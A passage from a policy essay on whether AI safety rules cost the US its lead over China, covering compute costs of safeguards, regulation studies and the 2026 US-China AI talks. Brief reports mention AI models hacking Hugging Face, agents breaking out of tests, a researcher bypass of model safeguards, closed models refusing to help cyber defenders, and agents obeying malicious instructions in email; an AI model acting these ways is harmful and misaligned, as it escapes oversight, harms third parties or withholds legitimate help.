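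Spending is also a poor measure of what a large developer gives up to do safety work, because few people can test a frontier model properly and many of them could be improving the model instead. Companies do not publish how many hours their researchers spend on safety work, or what those researchers would otherwise have produced.

### Safety work that speeds up development

Safety research has also made AI more useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, developed a way to train AI on human preferences. OpenAI later used it for InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the full-sized model, this extra training took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The method gave rise to the phrase "alignment tax", but it also helped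 create ChatGPT, the most successful AI product of its time.

Safety research can also reduce the computing power that safeguards need. The probe that did this for Anthropic's classifiers came from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Weak safeguards can also cause delays. The government imposed its export controls on Mythos and Fable after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed the cyber abilities of Mythos. Anthropic might have avoided the controls with stronger safeguards. Customers choosing an AI agent have reason to prefer one that ignores malicious instructions hidden in an email. This should help reliable models spread faster, though there is little direct evidence of how much safety increases sales.

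Critics can reply that some of this work is really capability research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) used standard benchmarks to give many AI models a general capability score, then checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks followed it. On several safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, scores rose closely with capability, so progress on them may show only that models have become more capable. Other results, such as resistance to jailbreaks, did not improve with capability, and more capable models contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

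Companies would train models to follow instructions even if they cared nothing about safety, because customers want it. The race argument is about the work that companies would skip if they could, such as blocking the rare user who wants help with a nerve agent. That work earns little money directly, so the gains from training on human feedback don't show that it pays for itself. Anthropic's classifiers are better evidence, since they do this kind of work and add about 1% overhead.

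### Evidence from other industries

Abiri's argument that rules cost little relies mostly on industries other than AI. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde proposed that well-designed environmental rules can push companies into innovations that repay some or all of the cost of compliance, an idea economists now call the Porter hypothesis. Abiri's most striking example is California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles, which helped Tesla grow.

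Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the research on environmental rules in 2017. They found that strict rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but that these effects are small compared with other influences. The rules encouraged cleaner technology, but the benefits did not seem large enough to cover the regulated companies' costs.

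The comparison with AI is also loose. A rule in favour of electric cars creates demand for a product that companies can sell, while a rule that requires tests for dangerous abilities creates demand for testers but doesn't give the developer a new product.

Some of Abiri's other examples prove less than they seem to:

- Britain's financial regulator lets selected firms try out new products under supervision in a "sandbox", which cut the time to authorisation by 40%. The comparison is with the regulator's normal procedure, so it shows that one kind of regulation is faster than another, not that regulation is faster than none.
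- A survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear rules as the main driver of growth concerned digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, although Abiri presents it as evidence about AI.
- The median time that the US Food and Drug Administration takes to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and set it deadlines. But a review of 9.9 months would still outlast every estimate of the American lead in the table above.

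The drug example shows that a regulator can work much faster with more staff and a deadline. An AI testing office with $10 million a year is more likely to keep companies waiting than a better-funded one, so a government that fears delay has a reason to fund its testers well.

The best evidence against Abiri comes from broad rules that apply to small firms as well as large ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, and launches of new ones fell by half. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examined French labour rules that apply once a company has 50 employees. Companies just below that size became less likely to innovate, and the economists estimated that the rules reduced innovation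 in the whole economy by about 5%. Abiri gives another example, the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and led many small banks to stop offering some loans.

Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can do harm, and cites the law professor Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and barriers to immigration. Both points are fair, but the argument that safety rules have low costs is strong for California's SB 53, which covers a handful of rich companies, and much weaker for Europe's duties for high-risk AI, which reach thousands of small ones.

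None of these studies measures how many months a rule delays progress at the frontier, which is the effect that matters most to the race argument. App launches, patents and bank expenses are all weak proxies for that delay.

### Which costs are large

| Cost | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against weapons | Small: about 1% of computing | Measured by the developer |
| Paperwork under frontier laws | Small for the companies covered | Rough estimates |
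| 30-day review before release | Small to moderate: at most a month, lost once | Arithmetic |
| 90-day review before release | Possibly large if the lead is three or four months | Arithmetic |
| Waiting before internal use | Probably large, and growing as AI speeds up research | Inference from METR's finding |
| Broad rules that reach small firms | Often large for those firms | Studies of other industries |
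| Crude safety training | Large, but much of it avoidable | Experiments on small models |
| Safety training of frontier models | Unknown | No public comparison |
| Researchers' time | Unknown | No public figures |

The measures that slow developers little are mostly those that politicians have fought over, such as published safety plans and short reviews before release. The race argument is much stronger against rules that would interrupt research inside the companies, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and Trump's testing order do not do that. A developer could settle part of the remaining uncertainty by publishing one model's scores before and after safety training, and the number of days testing delayed its release.

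## How domestic changes affect competition and cooperation between countries

The safety rules that American politicians have fought over would cost at most a few weeks of the country's lead. Weakening them may also have a cost abroad, if China takes it as a sign that the United States means to win at any price. Critics of race rhetoric fear a loop with five steps:

1. One government says it must win and loosens its oversight of AI.
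2. Officials in the rival country take this as evidence of what the first government intends.
3. People there who argue for caution lose influence.
4. The rival speeds up its own development or loosens its own rules.
5. The first government points to this response as proof that it was right to hurry.

The loop is a version of the security dilemma in international relations. One state does something to make itself safer, another feels less safe and responds, and both end up worse off, even if neither wanted a conflict. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when rivals can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes these preparations especially hard to tell apart, because the same data centre can train a medical model or a hacking one. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that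 AI will also favour attackers, for example by finding an enemy's missile submarines, though others expect countermeasures to work. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each conclude that they were stronger.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the result "mutually assured deregulation", a system in which each nation's pursuit of advantage leaves all of them vulnerable. The name plays on mutually assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could destroy it in return. Deregulation lacks that deterrent because a country that drops a safety rule faces no immediate retaliation. Untested systems also endanger that country as well as its rival.

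### What Washington signalled in Paris

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States then declined to sign the summit's non-binding declaration in favour of inclusive, safe and sustainable AI. About 60 countries and organisations supported it, including China.

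Britain also declined, but for nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesman said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. The two refusals looked like a common front to outsiders, although only one of the governments was arguing for less oversight.

Vance mainly complained about European rules on American technology companies. He brought up authoritarian regimes partly to warn other countries against buying their technology. The declaration didn't require anybody to do anything, so refusing to sign it removed no protection. The refusal mattered as a signal, and the US government sent others. Abiri notes that the Trump administration threatened to withdraw from international AI agreements and pressed allies to deregulate too. In July 2025, the Action Plan opened with its line about a race for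 "global dominance".

### How China reacted

Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

The best direct evidence for the second and third steps is this one remark by an unnamed participant, who may have been trying to influence the American guests. Sacks, an American who dislikes the race framing, relayed it to a publication that shares her view. She did not mention any Chinese rule that officials dropped or weakened as a result.

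Official Chinese statements only partly fit the loop. In an April 2025 speech to the Politburo, Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and urged self-reliance, but he also asked for faster work on AI laws and for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. The published Chinese summary of the speech does not name the United States.

One change in China does look like the fourth step. The State Council listed a general AI law among the bills it was preparing in 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 list promised only legislation for AI's "healthy development". The lists don't include reasons, and a slow economy and the success of DeepSeek are at least as plausible explanations as Vance's remarks.

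Other Chinese rules became stricter in the same period. Since September 2025, companies in China have had to label AI-generated content, a subject the American testing office had dropped from its tasks three months earlier. An amended cybersecurity law with a new article on AI risks took effect in January 2026. China's record since Paris is mixed, and no Chinese rule is known to cite American talk of dominance as a reason for less safety, so the third and fourth steps of the loop remain mostly an assertion.

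American retreat may have given Beijing a reason to look careful. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Chinese officials must have prepared this before reading the American plan, but the contrast suited them. The organisation opened in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracy, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. China presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. This is still competition with the United States, but competing to write international rules gives China a motive to keep some rules of its own.

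Chinese commentators seem to react more strongly to chip controls than to American deregulation. Before the September 2026 summit in Washington, Asia Times (2026) described a consensus among them that further curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. That is also a security dilemma, but American restrictions on China set it off, rather than missing safety rules in America.

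### The loop inside American politics

The evidence that advocates of caution lose influence is stronger for Washington than for Beijing. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules. Transformer reports that conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said that China was running a propaganda campaign against American data centres and that lawmakers who called for more regulation were "walking right into it".

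Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would soon lead the American side in talks with China, wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was letting "any nation other than the United States" set the global standard. In June he said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

Bessent's post shows how the last step of the loop could work without the fourth step. If American officials see a Chinese proposal for safety rules as an attempt to take over the global standard, China can confirm their fears by being careful as well as by being reckless. They also treat Chinese technical progress as confirmation, as David Sacks did with DeepSeek R1, although the model didn't show how strictly China regulated its developers.

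### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The Biden administration held one round of talks on AI with China, in Geneva in 2024. The second Trump administration held none in its first year, but agreed at the Beijing summit of May 2026 to start them. That agreement doesn't fit a simple loop, which would have made talks less likely each year. Ten months after the Action Plan, scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai wrote that the summit had helped to move AI into "a more pragmatic framework", and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

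In early September, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). The rhetoric had not softened when, on 20 September in Manhattan, he proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that affect national security.

On 24 September, hours before he received Xi at the White House, President Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is", that China agreed with him, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (Department of Justice). Xi then stood next to him and called for AI that stays "under human control". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most direct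 evidence that the race argument limited what the two countries could agree on, though they still agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel by the end of the visit.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The table compares what each side has put on record about the two meetings.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | White House fact sheet | State Council text, in nearly the same words |
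| Name of the technology, September | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | "AI" |
| Methods for testing models before release, November | Bessent expected an exchange | Not in the official account |
| "Joint guardrails", November | Trump, without details | Not in the official account |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Bessent, on television | Only a general wish for human control of AI |

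Only the dialogue and the incident channel appear in both governments' written statements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official passages, which differ mainly in whether they call the technology SI or AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it.

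The November results are vaguer. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump spoke of joint guardrails without explaining them. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should communicate more about safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

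The account of the military understanding comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the day after the summit that the leaders had agreed on it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said humans should always be involved and AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026). Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

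In November 2024, Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. Bessent's version covers far more of warfare, but China has not confirmed it in writing, and "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that someone chose the targets a week earlier.

The incident channel also lacks details. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

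### Chips and copied models

A tighter American chip rule took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips located in other countries. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

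The September talks took place in similar circumstances. The Next Web reported that on 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Bessent proposed the alert system twelve days later. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters.

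Neither measure weakens safety oversight (Biden's government restricted chips and strengthened testing at the same time), but both can make safety talks harder. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of China's new organisation, so his view was probably close to Beijing's. If Chinese officials think that safety is a pretext for holding China back, they will distrust even sincere American safety proposals.

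The accusations of copying complicate Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods, because a detailed explanation of how to test a model can reveal how the model works. The American testing office, which would have the most to share, is also planning guidance on stopping foreign companies from copying American models.

So far the American and Chinese governments have mostly kept cooperation separate from competition. American officials left export controls out of the September proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. China went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting despite the chip rule. In July 2024, however, it had suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

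### What a weak testing office means for diplomacy

A government can only warn another country about incidents it knows of. If an American model broke into a Chinese company's network, the developer would probably find out first, and no federal AI law requires it to tell the US government. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious incidents, but to a state office. So the American official responsible for warning China might learn of the break-in from the Chinese government.

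In the summer of 2026, American and Chinese AI were both involved in a single cyberattack, one in the attack and the other in the defence. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that closed American models had refused to help his team defend itself because of their safeguards. Roytburg reports that the team used an open Chinese model instead.

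Checking a rival's claims is harder than reporting an accident. CAISI, the American office, can test China's open-weight models, but it would need China's permission to test closed or unreleased ones. Chinese officials would find it even harder to check a claim about an American model, because CAISI no longer publishes results on particular models. They would have to rely on the company that made the model or on the British institute, which still publishes results but works for a close American ally.

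Each country also needs someone to speak for its experts. Treasury Secretary Bessent can't be expected to explain how to measure whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. CAISI's staff can, but the office has little money and has been told to track competition with China and resist foreign rules. A Chinese scientist who received a data request from such an office might reasonably wonder what the request was for. China's safety association, which includes state institutes, would raise similar doubts in Washington.

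Lack of money is probably a bigger handicap for CAISSI in diplomacy than lack of independence. Technical talks between rivals have arguably never depended on neutral experts. The scientists at the 1958 Geneva talks on nuclear tests worked for governments in the middle of an arms race. The planned move of three CAISSI officials to the White House might even help, because negotiators want to know that their counterparts have influence with the president. But the American scientists in Geneva had the support of a growing research programme, while CAISSI is short of money.

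### Whether strength or restraint brings a rival to the table

Dario Amodei's proposal that democracies should get ahead and then offer others a share of the benefits assumes that a rival negotiates when it is losing. The Cold War offers some support for this. In November 1983 the United States began to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe to match Soviet ones, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on such weapons. They returned in 1985, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to scrap the whole class. Supporters of negotiating from strength emphasise the treaty, while critics point to the gap of more than a year in the talks. Both groups also have to account for Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power just as the talks resumed and wanted to spend less on weapons.

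In 2026 the United States was the stronger country, and China wanted something in return. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. But the United States did not open the controls to negotiation, so its strongest source of leverage can't have directly secured the incident channel. The United States also proposed the channel itself.

According to Asia Times, Chinese state media reversed Amodei's theory, saying that Washington asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Each government can thus tell its own public that its rival entered the talks out of weakness. This makes it easier for politicians to meet, but it also leads both sides to conclude that racing works.

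The opposing view is that racing destroys the trust an agreement needs. The best evidence for this view is the remark Sacks heard in Shanghai and Trump's decision to protect the American lead by refusing to add guardrails. In an older example, a U-2 flight searching for Soviet weapons ended the 1960 Paris summit and with it a chance to limit those weapons. But the United States and China took their most concrete steps on AI safety within weeks of some of the harshest American rhetoric of the year, so hostile talk does not rule out every agreement.

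Shared fear may explain the timing of the September announcement better than strength or trust. The announcement followed a summer in which AI agents broke out of tests, and weeks of calls for stricter rules. The day before Trump received Xi, Amodei told the Security Council that "no leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone". Sam Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which weakens any claim by the company that nobody can slow down.

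Fear of accidents is enough to produce some agreements. Washington and Moscow hardly trusted each other when they set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. A limit on how AI is developed or used is harder to agree on, because each side needs to know that the other is keeping to it. Amodei proposed starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways for governments to check each other's promises, and only then a global alert system. The two governments began with the alert system, which requires the least trust and inspection of the three.

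Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Publishing a written version of the military understanding, or naming the office that will answer the incident channel, would go further than what they published in Shenzhen.
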